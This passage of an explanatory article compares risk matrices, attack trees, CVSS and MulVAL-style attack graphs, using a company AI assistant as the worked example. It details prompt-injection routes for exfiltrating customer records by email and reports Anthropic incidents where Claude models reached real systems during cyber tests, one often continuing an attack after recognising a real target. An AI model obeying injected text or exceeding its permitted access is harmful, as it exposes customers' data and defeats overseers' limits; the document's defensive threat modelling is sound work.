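Suppose likelihood levels 1, 2 and 3 mean 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100%, and impact levels 1, 2 and 3 start at $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million. Each extra point on either scale then multiplies the expected loss by roughly ten. Adding the two ratings, rather than multiplying them, ranks threats roughly by expected loss, as long as both scales use the same multiple. Levine (2012) found in *Improving risk matrices* that a logarithmic grid is better at separating hazards whose risks differ greatly in size.

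Adding levels that each span a factor of ten does not eliminate reversals. Threat X still ranks above threat Y, because X gets 3 + 3 = 6 and Y gets 2 + 3 = 5. The Ministry of Defence points out that risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell of such a grid. A total of 5 covers expected losses from $10,000 to $1 million, and a total of 6 covers $100,000 to $10 million. Because these ranges overlap, the lower-ranked threat can have an expected loss up to ten times larger. Totals two points apart do not overlap, so a 6 always represents a larger expected loss than a 4, provided that the ratings are correct and no level is open-ended. A team can therefore rely on gaps of two or more points and ignore gaps of one. Multiplying ordinary ratings offers no such simple rule. If the team has likelihood and impact estimates for X and Y, it can avoid the remaining error by multiplying those instead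 of rounding them to levels.

Readers may also misunderstand a logarithmic grid. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Matrices were not always easier to understand than plain text. When each level was five times the one below, labelling the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped people more than labelling them 1 to 5. It is also valid to multiply the labels that go up to 625, because they match the real ratios between levels, unlike the new labels given earlier to the assistant's impact levels.

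Defenders also argue that a matrix needs less precision if a team uses it only for screening, to decide which threats deserve further study. The Ministry of Defence recommends it as a "coarse sift" early in a project. This works if the cut-off allows for the matrix's error. With the logarithmic levels above, a team that wants to keep every threat with an expected loss of $100,000 or more must keep totals of 5 as well as 6. It can safely discard threats with a total of 4 because their expected loss cannot exceed $100,000. With the original products and a cut-off of 10, the team would discard Y and might never discover the mistake, because only the threats it keeps get further study.

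The way a team divides threats into entries can cause the same mistake. The Ministry of Defence warns of "accident splitting", which means dividing one issue into several that each look less risky. Suppose prompt injection has a 12% chance of causing a $2 million loss this year, with about half of that chance coming from email and half from shared documents. A single entry scores 3 × 4 = 12 on the original scale. If the team splits it into two entries of about 6%, each scores 2 × 4 = 8 and falls below the cut-off. Specific entries are easier to rate, but a team should recombine related ones before discarding any.

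### Threats that depend on one another

A matrix considers each threat separately, which makes it difficult to add threats together. Vatanpour and colleagues report that ISO, the international standards body, lists among the method's limitations that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. A row also doesn't show whether one event leads to another. In the drilling example, Thomas and colleagues assumed that the three outcomes were independent, but acknowledged that a blowout implies a loss of well control.

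For the company assistant, poisoning and theft of the model's files can both begin with the same stolen staff account. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that an intruder gets in this way and, once in, has a 20% chance of poisoning the data and an independent 20% chance of stealing the model. Each attack then has a 2% chance per year. Treating the two rows as unrelated would put the chance of both in the same year at 2% × 2%, or 0.04%. The actual chance is 10% × 20% × 20%, or 0.4%, which is ten times higher.

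The connection also affects which protections are worth buying. Better protection for staff accounts that halved the chance of a break-in would halve the risk of both poisoning and theft. If the team compares cost and benefit one row at a time, it may reject the protection as too expensive for either threat alone, even though it would be worth the money for the two together.

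## How does attack-path analysis score a threat?

A team can draw attack paths by hand as an attack tree or have software generate them as an attack graph. After scoring the steps of each path, the team needs rules for combining the step scores into a score for the path, and then the path scores into a score for the attacker's goal.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the idea with a safe. The goal at the root is opening the safe. Below it are four ways to do so: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Each of these can have its own branches. For example, an attacker could learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from the owner, perhaps with a bribe.

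Most nodes in this tree are OR nodes, where any one of the branches below is enough, but an AND node requires all of them. To overhear the combination, for example, attackers must listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination in it.

Some later trees add an ordered AND, or SAND (sequential AND), whose steps must happen in a fixed order. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack trees to a healthcare assistant and uses SAND to connect each attack to its preconditions, which must be true before the attack can work. For example, an intruder who wants to alter a user's prompt on its way to the model must first get into the channel that carries it.

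Schneier's simplest scoring method marks each step at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. In the example, the only possible ways into the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner, so the owner knows which attacks to defend against.

A threat's score also depends on the attacker. Schneier points out that organised criminals can afford expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison, whereas bored graduate students studying a system usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. A team can therefore remove the branches that its likely attackers would not or could not use, and rank the rest.

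A tree can also correct a team's idea of which attacks are most dangerous. Schneier drew one for reading a message encrypted with the email program PGP. People worried about whether to use a 1024-bit or a 2048-bit key, but the tree contained much easier attacks that a longer key would not block, such as recording what the victim types.

### Three ways to combine scores

Instead of possible and impossible, a team can give each step a number. There are three usual ways to combine the numbers:

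| Type of score | At an OR node | At an AND or ordered AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost | Take the cheapest branch | Add the branches |
| Probability of success | Take 1 minus the chance that every branch fails | Multiply the branches |
| Exploitability score | Take the highest branch (the easiest option) | Take the lowest branch (the hardest required step) |

Schneier applies the cost rule to a safe, where the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the company raised the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a successful bribe cost $80,000, the cost of the attack would rise only to $60,000, because the attacker could hire thugs to threaten that person instead. Making one path more expensive helps only until another path becomes the cheapest. The owner can also ignore any attack that costs more than the contents of the safe are worth.

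With probabilities, the team multiplies the steps at an AND node. If they happen in order, the second probability must be the chance of success once the first step has worked. At an OR node, the calculation depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can try only one route has the probability of the best one. If the attacker can try them all, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is:

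1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) …

The third rule assumes that an attacker picks the easiest option and that the hardest required step determines how difficult the whole attack is. The team compares scores across steps without adding or multiplying them, so renumbering the levels cannot change the ranking. This avoids the matrix's problem with ordinal ratings, but the rule ignores every required step except the hardest.

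### The assistant's tree for stolen customer data

Suppose an outsider wants the customer records that the company assistant can query. The assistant exports records only by email, so every path ends with an outbound email that has to get past the company's filter. The security team draws the following tree and estimates the chance that each step works if someone tries it:

- Customer records reach the outsider (ordered AND)
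  - The attacker gets the assistant to write an email containing the records (OR)
    - Injected email: a message with hidden instructions reaches the assistant (0.9), and the model obeys it (0.2)
    - Stolen password: the attacker logs in as an employee and asks for the records (0.1)
    - Planted document: a file with hidden instructions gets into the shared documents (0.1), and the model obeys it (0.3)
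  - The outbound email gets through (0.5)

Multiplying along each path gives its score:

| Path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Injected email | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Stolen password | 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Planted document | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.015 |

The injected email ranks first and the stolen password second. The team's matrix had no row for the stolen password because the team had listed attacks on the assistant rather than ways to get the records. Attack-path analysis starts from what the attacker wants, which makes such a route easier to notice.

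To find the total for the goal, the team works out the chance that at least one route produces the email. The three routes have probabilities of 0.18, 0.1 and 0.03 before the outbound step, so the chance is:

1 − (0.82 × 0.9 × 0.97) ≈ 0.284

Multiplying this by 0.5 gives about 0.142. Adding the three path scores would give 0.155, which is too high because it counts some cases more than once. Treating the paths as fully independent would give about 0.148, which is still slightly too high because it gives the attacker three separate chances to get past the filter, whereas the team assumes that the filter stops either all emails of this kind or none.

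The total measures exploitability, not likelihood, since it assumes that someone tries all three routes once.

The team can now change a number in the tree to see what a control would achieve:

| Control | Change in the tree | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.142 |
| Prevent all password theft | 0.1 becomes 0 | 0.102 |
| Train the model to obey injected text half as often | 0.2 becomes 0.1, and 0.3 becomes 0.15 | 0.097 |
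| Block every injected email | 0.9 becomes 0 | 0.064 |
| Require an employee to approve outbound email | 0.5 becomes 0.05 | 0.014 |

The main argument for attack-path analysis is that it shows which control is worth most. The approval rule applies to the outbound email, a step that several paths need, so it weakens them all. A team that looked only at the ranking of paths would concentrate on injected email instead. Even a perfect defence against injected email would leave a total more than four times as high as the approval rule would, because the attacker could still use a password or a document.

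Part of the difference comes from the strength of the approval rule, which the team expects to stop nine in ten of the emails that would otherwise get through. A weaker control that halved the chance at the outbound step would reduce the total to 0.071. That is still lower than the 0.097 from halving the chance that the model obeys, which doesn't reduce the risk from stolen passwords.

The team can also compare these benefits with the cost of the controls. If an attack were certain this year and a leak would cost $1 million, the approval rule would reduce the expected loss by about $128,000, and the extra training would reduce it by about $45,000. The approval rule might be a poor choice if employees spent more than $128,000 worth of time reading emails, or if they soon began approving every email without reading it.

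The choice of combination rule can change the ranking. Suppose an attacker must spend either $3,000 to develop instructions that the model obeys or $500 to buy a stolen password, and in both cases another $1,000 to disguise the records so that they pass the filter. The injected email path then costs $4,000 and the password path $1,500, so ranking by total cost puts the password path first, even though it is less likely to work. Whether cost or likelihood matters more depends on the attacker's budget.

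### Scoring the steps with CVSS

The probabilities in the assistant's tree are the team's guesses. A team that doesn't trust its guesses can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software vulnerabilities. Part of it is a separate score for exploitability. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

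Each letter pair stands for a factor whose weight the assessor looks up:

| Factor | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV (attack vector) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local access 0.55; physical access 0.2 |
| AC (attack complexity) | Whether the attack needs preparation or special knowledge | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| PR (privileges required) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; ordinary user 0.62; administrator 0.27 |
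| UI (user interaction) | Whether a legitimate user must do something, such as open a file | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |

The two lower weights for privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5 if the attack can also affect systems under someone else's control. The easiest possible attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs neither privileges nor a user's help:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

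If the same attack has high complexity, 0.44 replaces 0.77 and the score falls to 2.22. The hardest combination scores about 0.12.

Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, note that the specification never explains why the weights have these exact values. The group that maintains CVSS labelled a set of real vulnerabilities by severity, then hired mathematicians to find an equation that reproduced the labels. Mell and colleagues later had 12 of the group's experts compare 66 common types of vulnerability. The overall CVSS scores were on average only 0.13 points from scores that fully agreed with the experts' combined judgement.

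The equation therefore summarizes expert opinion well. However, the mathematicians fitted it to opinions about severity, not to records of attacks. An exploitability of 3.89 isn't a probability, and an attack that scores twice as high as another isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

Nagaraja and Bahsi show how to use these scores in a tree. For each step, they look for a published vulnerability that involves a similar technique and copy its exploitability factors. If several fit, they use the highest-scoring one. When an attack on a language model has no published equivalent, they adapt the factors of the closest vulnerability and record their reasons. They then apply the third combination rule, taking the highest score at an OR node and the lowest at an AND or ordered AND node.

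They also make one adjustment. If at least half of the alternative preconditions for an attack have high complexity, they rate the attack itself as highly complex too, on the theory that a fragile foothold makes the next step harder. Without this adjustment, the assistant's steps might score as follows:

| Step | Reason for the score | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| An injected email reaches the assistant | Anyone can send one | 3.89 |
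| The model obeys the injected text | High complexity | 2.22 |
| The attacker steals a password | An employee must fall for a fake login page | 2.84 |
| The attacker plants a document | The attacker needs an ordinary account | 2.84 |
| The outbound email gets through | The attacker needs the assistant's ordinary access | 2.84 |

The injected email and the planted document both score 2.22, because the hardest step in each is getting the model to follow the injected text. The stolen password scores 2.84, so it is the easiest path and sets the goal's score. Training the model to resist injected text would therefore leave the goal's score unchanged. Requiring approval of outbound email would add user interaction to the final step, lowering the scores of that step, all three paths and the goal to 2.07. The approval rule is the better defence under both methods, although the easiest path differs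 between them.

An attack's impact enters the calculation only once, at the goal. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that counting harm at every step would count the same harm repeatedly, and that the same step can lead to goals of different severity. For instance, hijacking a session is equally easy whether the intruder then steals records or tampers with medical advice.

CVSS scores impact from three possible losses: confidentiality, integrity (the accuracy of data) and availability. Each counts as 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if absent. When an attack stays within one system, the formulas are:

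impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

overall score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

Stealing the assistant's customer records causes a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity or availability, so its impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 2.84 gives an overall score of 6.5 after rounding up, and the approval rule reduces it to 5.7. Unlike most matrices, CVSS adds impact to exploitability instead of multiplying them.

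Some useful controls don't change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi exclude alerts, logs and audits from the exploitability calculation because they limit the damage after an attack but don't make the attack harder to carry out. A team that ranked its spending only by how much it reduced path scores would never buy these controls.

### Attack graphs and MulVAL

A team can draw an attack tree by hand for one assistant, but not for every route through a network of thousands of machines. They would also have to redraw it whenever someone changed a firewall or installed a program. An attack graph, usually generated by software, links system facts to attack steps and shows every path the rules allow.

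The best-known open-source generator is MulVAL, which Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, built at Princeton University. Its input includes the known vulnerabilities on each machine, the programs running there, the connections that the firewalls permit, and the access that each user should have. MulVAL stores this information as facts in a logical language called Datalog and applies general rules to them. In plain English, one of its rules is:

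*Suppose a program accepts connections from the network and has a flaw that lets a remote attacker take over its privileges. If an attacker can connect to that program, the attacker can run any code on its machine with those privileges.*

Another rule covers movement between machines. If an attacker can run code on one machine, and the network lets that machine connect to a second, then the attacker can connect to the second machine. This conclusion may satisfy a precondition of the first rule, so the software can alternate between the two rules to trace how an intruder could move through the network.

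*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) divides the graph's nodes into facts, actions and privileges. An action works like an AND node, since the attacker needs every fact and privilege that leads to it. A privilege works like an OR node, since an attacker may be able to gain it through any of several actions.

The number of possible states of a network grows exponentially, so listing them all soon becomes unmanageable. MulVAL avoids this by assuming that attackers never lose anything they have gained, so no successful step makes another impossible. The software therefore only has to record whether an attacker can obtain each privilege, not every order in which they could obtain them. This let Ou and colleagues analyse networks of thousands of machines in seconds. On a real network with hundreds of users, MulVAL found vulnerabilities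 that would have let an attacker break the access policy, and the administrators acted on the result.

The first version of MulVAL had 24 rules, which describe general methods of attack. A newly discovered software flaw therefore usually requires a new fact but not a new rule. A new kind of attack needs new rules, and researchers have often added them. Tayouri and colleagues found 938 publications that mentioned MulVAL by February 2022, of which 38 extended its rules.

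The original program worked out whether an attack was possible, much like Schneier's simplest trees. Later researchers attached probabilities to the nodes to rank the possible attacks.

### Bitton's extension to machine learning

An attacker who changes a file of training data can alter the decisions of a model running on a different machine. Ordinary attack-graph programs don't represent this effect because they treat training data like any other file. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL to include such effects. The paper predates the spread of language-model assistants, and its eight categories of threat include evasion, corrupted models and model extraction, but not prompt injection.

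CVSS did not cover these attacks, so the researchers created a similar score based on the opinions of eight experts. The experts used the analytic hierarchy process, comparing attributes of attacks two at a time rather than rating whole attacks. For example, they judged whether an attacker would find it harder to obtain data resembling the training set or to manipulate what a sensor records, and how much harder on a nine-level scale.

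The method groups the attributes, and experts compare only those in the same group, to keep the number of questions manageable. It also checks each expert's answers for contradictions, such as rating A above B, B above C, and C above A. Experts whose answers were too inconsistent had to revise them. The researchers then averaged the experts' weights and used them to calculate a severity score for each attack.

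The experts' agreement was 0.75 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Bitton and colleagues count anything above 0.6 as strong. The experts thought access to the deployed model's file was the hardest for an attacker to obtain. They also considered tampering and leaks more severe than making a system unavailable.

Black-box evasion attacks scored near the top. The attacker cannot see inside the model but can send it inputs and observe its decisions. One high-scoring version gradually adjusts an input until the decision changes. Another develops the altered input on a substitute model and then uses it on the real one. Model extraction through queries also scored highly. All of these attacks require little beyond the ability to use the model.

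Poisoning scored fairly low despite its large impact, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data. The experts weighted an attack's prerequisites more heavily than either its impact or its success rate, so the ranking mostly reflects exploitability, not how often each attack happens.

Poisoning scores low on the assumption that outsiders cannot easily reach the training data. This is reasonable for the company assistant, which is trained on the company's own examples, but less reasonable for a model trained on public web pages. An attacker may then only need to buy a web domain that the training set lists, as Vassilev and colleagues describe.

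The extension to MulVAL makes such preconditions explicit. It adds facts about models, training data and data processing, along with rules for attacks on them. The rule for black-box evasion has five preconditions, including access to the model's decisions and knowledge of its task. The corresponding rule for poisoning has ten, including that the attacker can change both the training examples and their labels, and that the company retrains the model on the altered data.

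Bitton and colleagues tried the extension on a small invented network. A public prediction service runs a model that the company retrains every hour on data from an internal database. An attacker who wants the model to make a wrong decision has two paths:

| | Evasion path | Poisoning path |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Query the prediction service, then send it an altered input | Take over the public web server, break into the database from there, then poison the training data |
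| Probability | 0.6 | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 ≈ 0.15 |
| Impact | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk (probability × impact) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The two intrusion steps get their probabilities from CVSS complexity ratings, with 0.71 for low complexity and 0.61 for medium. The poisoning step gets 0.35 because the researchers rated its performance as low. (Their printed formula for attacks on models gives the highest probability to the lowest performance, apparently by mistake, and the worked example reverses it.)

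Poisoning has twice the impact, but evasion is about four times as likely to succeed, so the company should deal with evasion first. Attack-path analysis ends by multiplying probability by impact, as a matrix does. But it calculates the probability from the specific steps of an attack, so anyone who disagrees with the ranking can see which number to challenge. The steps also show that repairing the database would block the poisoning path but not evasion.

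### Attack graphs for language-model agents

The most direct successor for language models, *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025), comes from the same university, Ben-Gurion in Israel. It extends MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents work together. An analyst first describes the application as a set of facts: which agent receives the user's request, which tools each agent can use, which agents interact with the internet, and how the agents pass information to one another. For example, one agent may send its output straight to the next, or store it in a long-term memory that another agent reads days later.

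An injected instruction can travel between agents much as an intruder moves between machines. Suppose the company split its assistant into one agent that reads incoming email and another that queries customer records. The second agent would never see an outsider's message, but it might still obey an attacker's instruction if the first agent passed on a summary containing it. A graph that includes the connection between the two agents would show this path.

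ATAG also requires data on which attacks work on which models. Ordinary software has public catalogues of vulnerabilities, but Gandhi and colleagues found no standard equivalent for language models, so they started one. Each entry lists an attack from a published source, the exact model version it worked on, the tools and permissions involved, its success rate and its severity. One entry describes an attack that steals data from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 by poisoning the documents the model retrieves.

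Recording the model version is sensible, but somebody has to keep testing, because success rates go out of date, as CAISI's tests showed.

Gandhi and colleagues carried out multi-step attacks on test versions of a trip planner and an automatic email responder, then used ATAG to generate graphs that included the same attacks. The graphs covered prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and agents with more power than they needed. This shows that ATAG can represent realistic attacks on agents, but it is weaker evidence that ATAG would find unknown ones, because the researchers already knew which attacks they wanted the graphs to contain.

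*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes growing use of language-model agents to build the graphs, including systems that extract attack steps from written reports and diagrams of past attacks. This could remove much of the work of modelling a system by hand.

*GARAGE* (2026) tests the idea on cars. In one case, researchers had already confirmed two attack paths, one through a physical port and one through a fake mobile-phone mast. Claude 4.5 Sonnet reconstructed both and proposed further entry points and techniques. Its graph for a BMW i3 had 21 nodes and 59 connections, and the paths from six entry points all passed through the car's central gateway, a shared step like the assistant's outbound email. The extra paths could be real or plausible mistakes, so a team would need to test them before ranking them.

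*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) gives the language model a narrower job. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o write the rules, and MulVAL applies them. Each step in the resulting paths is either a recorded fact or the result of a named rule, so a person can check why the software treats that step as possible. The model can still write a wrong rule, but the error is in one place where a reviewer can find it. The graphs are for AI agents that test the security of websites and other systems, not for assessing attacks on the agents themselves.

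## What does attack-path analysis leave out?

Attack-path analysis shows how an attack would work and which controls would stop it, but only for the paths in the diagram. Its scores also rest on assumptions about how the steps depend on one another and how often the attacker tries.

### Paths nobody drew

Leaving a path out of the tree treats its probability as zero. This makes the goal look harder to reach than it is, and can make a control look more effective than it is. The company assistant's tree assumes that customer records can leave only by email. Suppose the assistant can also save files to a folder that outsiders can open, and that this exit works half the time, independently of the email filter. An attacker who tries both exits then succeeds with a probability of about 0.21 instead of 0.14. Requiring approval for outbound email reduced the probability of success to 0.014 in the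 original tree, but with the folder included it reduces it only to about 0.15, because the attacker no longer needs email.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during tests of how well they could break into fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither the company nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The exercises may have seemed low-risk because everything in them was fictional. An attack tree that assumed the models had no internet access would have had no branch leading to the internet, and scoring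 the other branches carefully would not have revealed the omission.

Anthropic says checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A team can do the same for any tree by listing the boundaries the tree relies on and trying to cross each one. For the assistant, this would mean trying to get a dummy customer record out by every route except email.

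*Focus on high priority threats*, a post on the blog of the security consultancy Shostack + Friends, also points out that an attack tree records an analysis but gives no guidance for finding other ways to reach the goal. It suggests combining trees with a more structured search. In one common version, the team draws how data flows through the system and checks the parts for the six STRIDE threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

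A structured search still depends on its list of threats. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to a real business system that uses language models to process customers' emails and write market reports. One method added AI threats to STRIDE, another used a list of attacks on data, models and inputs, and the third, ThreatFinderAI, built attack graphs. They compared the results with OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications, nine of which applied to the system. ThreatFinderAI found threats in four of the nine categories, including prompt injection and poisoning. None of the methods found threats involving outside suppliers or models with more power than they needed. The study covered only one system, and the graphs that Gandhi and colleagues generated included agents with too much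 power, so the gap probably comes from the lists of threats rather than from attack graphs themselves.

Software-generated graphs can also miss paths because their input is incomplete. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of real attacks. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations, scanned 199 machines for vulnerabilities, and gave the results to MulVAL. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days. They compromised 29% of the machines that MulVAL had classed as impossible to compromise, more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible to compromise.

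Sommestad and Sandström see little reason to doubt MulVAL's logic when its input is correct. They mainly blame the vulnerability scanner and the way MulVAL interpreted the scanner's data, and they cite earlier work in which scanners found only about half of a network's vulnerabilities. The experiment favored the attackers, since the simulated employees clicked every link and opened every attachment. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat the absence of a path as proof of safety.

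A risk matrix has the same weakness, because a threat nobody lists gets no score. The assistant's matrix, for instance, left out the stolen password. But a missing path is especially harmful when a team uses a tree to argue that one control protects every route.

### Long paths and shared steps

Scoring a path by its hardest step ignores the path's length. A path of ten steps, each with an exploitability of 2.84, scores 2.84, the same as a single such step, even though the attacker has ten chances to fail or get caught. Nagaraja and Bahsi's adjustment for difficult preconditions can raise the rated difficulty of an individual attack, but it does not depend on the number of steps.

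Multiplying the probabilities of the steps accounts for the length of an attack path. If each step works nine times in ten, a one-step attack succeeds 90% of the time and a ten-step attack only 35%. But a team that rates each step without supposing that the earlier ones have worked is usually assuming that the steps are independent.

Suppose an attack requires a model to obey three injected instructions, each of which it obeys 20% of the time. If the three outcomes are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If a trick that works on one instruction always works on the other two, the attack succeeds 20% of the time, 25 times as often.

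As long as success at one step never makes another less likely, a path's true probability lies between the product of its steps' probabilities and the smallest of them. If one path's product is higher than another path's smallest step probability, the first path is more likely to succeed, however closely the steps depend on one another. Otherwise, the team has to investigate how the steps depend on one another before it can be sure which path is more likely to succeed.

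Treating whole paths as independent causes a different error. For the assistant, whose paths share the email filter, this error only raised the total from 0.142 to 0.148. It is much larger when many paths are likely to reach a shared step that rarely works. Suppose ten paths each have a 90% chance of reaching the outbound email step, which has a 5% chance of working for all of them and otherwise works for none. The true total is about 0.05, but treating the paths as independent gives 0.37. A team that made this mistake would badly undervalue the approval rule.

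In a small tree, the team can avoid the error by counting the shared step once, as the assistant's security team did. For larger networks, Tayouri and colleagues describe Bayesian attack graphs, in which tables give the probability of each result for every combination of earlier results. These graphs handle dependence properly, but somebody has to fill in the tables. In their 2022 survey, they wrote that they knew of no tool that generated such graphs.

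### One attempt or many

An attack that works only 1% of the time is much more dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. With fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A step's probability therefore means little unless the team also states how many attempts it assumes. The number of attempts can change which controls are worth buying. The table shows the injected-email path to the assistant's customer records, assuming that attempts are independent and that the outbound filter stops either all the resulting emails or none.

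| Control | One injected email | Fifty injected emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Train the model to obey half as often | 0.045 | 0.50 |
| Block the sender after three attempts | 0.09 | 0.22 |

The training halves the risk from a single email but makes almost no difference against an attacker who sends fifty. Blocking the sender works better against repeated attempts, unless the attacker switches to another address. The effect of the approval rule depends on whether employees judge each email independently. If they had a 5% chance of approving every suspicious outbound email and otherwise rejected them all, the rule would reduce the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds to 0.05. That chance would be 0.36 if each email had its own 5% chance of being approved.

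The independence formula can overestimate the attacker's success, as it did for the Claude Opus 4.5 benchmark, so measuring success over a realistic number of attempts is better than extrapolating from one.

A single test can also mislead a team about how a model usually behaves. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Anthropic initially treated this as an encouraging sign, but when it re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

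An average over many tests can also hide important differences between them. Anthropic's first review found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. All six took place in environments from the same partner, and four were runs of the same exercise. Applying the average to that exercise would have greatly underestimated the risk.

The number of users matters as well as the attacker's persistence. Microsoft points out that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a worldwide service. In a company assistant that handles 2,000 requests a day, it would happen about once every 500 days.

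### Losing sight of the harm

An attack tree compares routes to one goal and does not show which goal matters most. Suppose the assistant's security team draws a second tree for flooding the service and finds a total probability of success of 0.6, compared with 0.142 for stealing customer records. If attackers are certain to try both, and flooding would cost $20,000 while a leak would cost $1 million, the expected loss is $142,000 from a leak and $12,000 from flooding, even though flooding is more likely to succeed.

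The team can solve this by estimating the impact of each goal, as it would for a matrix. It may also need to split a goal into separate ones if its paths cause different amounts of harm. An injected email might extract only a few records before someone notices, costing $50,000, while an intruder with a stolen password might copy the whole database, costing $1 million. If the paths have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.05, the expected losses are $4,500 and $50,000, so the stolen password deserves more attention even though the injected email is the easier route.

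Some harms have no attacker and so no attack path. An employee might trust the assistant's incorrect summary of a contract, or use its answers for a purpose that nobody tested. Microsoft recommends including such accidents and overreliance in a threat analysis, along with gradual harms such as the loss of users' trust. The three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested were weak in this area. None found threats in OWASP's misinformation category, and seven members of the company's development team gave all three their lowest ratings for identifying threats that involve people and organisations.

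A ranking of attacks can reasonably leave out accidents, but the company may have to pay for protection against both from the same budget. Microsoft's remedy is to identify what needs protecting, including users' safety and trust, before considering attacks. A team could also draw a fault tree, which can include honest mistakes because its root is an unwanted event rather than an attacker's goal. Fault trees suit a definite event, such as sending a file to the wrong customer, better than a slow decline in trust.

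Microsoft goes further and argues that impact alone should determine a threat's priority, while likelihood should determine the type of response. For example, a rare but severe failure might need human review, while a frequent one might need an automatic control. Microsoft's reason is that multiplying a high impact by a low likelihood creates false comfort in very large services. The warning is useful, but the rule doesn't help a team choose between two equally severe threats when it can address only one.

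### Building the graph and keeping it current

The first attack-graph programs were designed to list every possible state of a network. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols* (2019) gives an early example with five machines and eight ways to exploit them. The program took two hours to produce a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections.

If an attacker could control any combination of 30 machines, the network would have more than a billion possible states. A real network's structure rules out many of these, but millions can remain. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) modelled 150 computers, 30 of which had a vulnerability. The resulting 13.5-gigabyte graph had 5.9 million states and 56.6 million connections. Two machines in a research cluster generated it in 137 seconds, but it is too large for anyone to review by hand.

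MulVAL avoids most of this growth by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained. Tayouri and colleagues estimate that its work grows between the square and the cube of the network's size, so doubling the network multiplies the work by four to eight. Grouping similar machines reduces the work further, and *FASHION* (2019) cites earlier research that handled 40,000 machines this way. It also cites a method for graphs with probabilities that took 1 to 46 minutes for 100 machines.

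MulVAL's assumption that an attacker's influence is permanent is less suitable for AI agents. An injected instruction may disappear when a conversation ends, unless the agent has saved it to memory. If it does disappear, a graph built on this assumption will include paths that do not work.

Even a small graph can contain too many paths to review one by one. A graph with ten stages and three options at each stage has only 30 attack steps but 59,049 paths. Software can find the easiest path without listing them all, but only if the scores and the facts behind them are correct. Someone has to update those facts when staff change permissions, install software or connect the agent to new data.

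A new tool can change an agent's attack tree considerably because it may give an attacker both a way in and a way out. The assistant's tree has three ways to obtain the records and one exit, email, which makes three paths. If the company lets the assistant read and send calendar invitations, an attacker can also hide instructions in an invitation or use one to carry the records out. The tree then has four ways to obtain the records and two exits, which makes eight paths. Requiring approval for outbound email protects only the four that end in email. Tayouri and colleagues warn that a change near the root may require changes to the entire tree, and an exit is usually close to the root.

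Doing this by hand takes time from several people. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) cites guidance that a threat-modelling session usually lasts 90 to 120 minutes and involves people from several teams, such as development, security and business. Most systems of any complexity need more than one session. In the survey by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the developers rated ThreatFinderAI best for the effort it would require, perhaps because it was the only one of the three methods with its own software. They rated the methods from a report, without having used them. They also asked for templates, short training sessions and a connection to their existing work-tracking system.

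### Can language models draft the trees?

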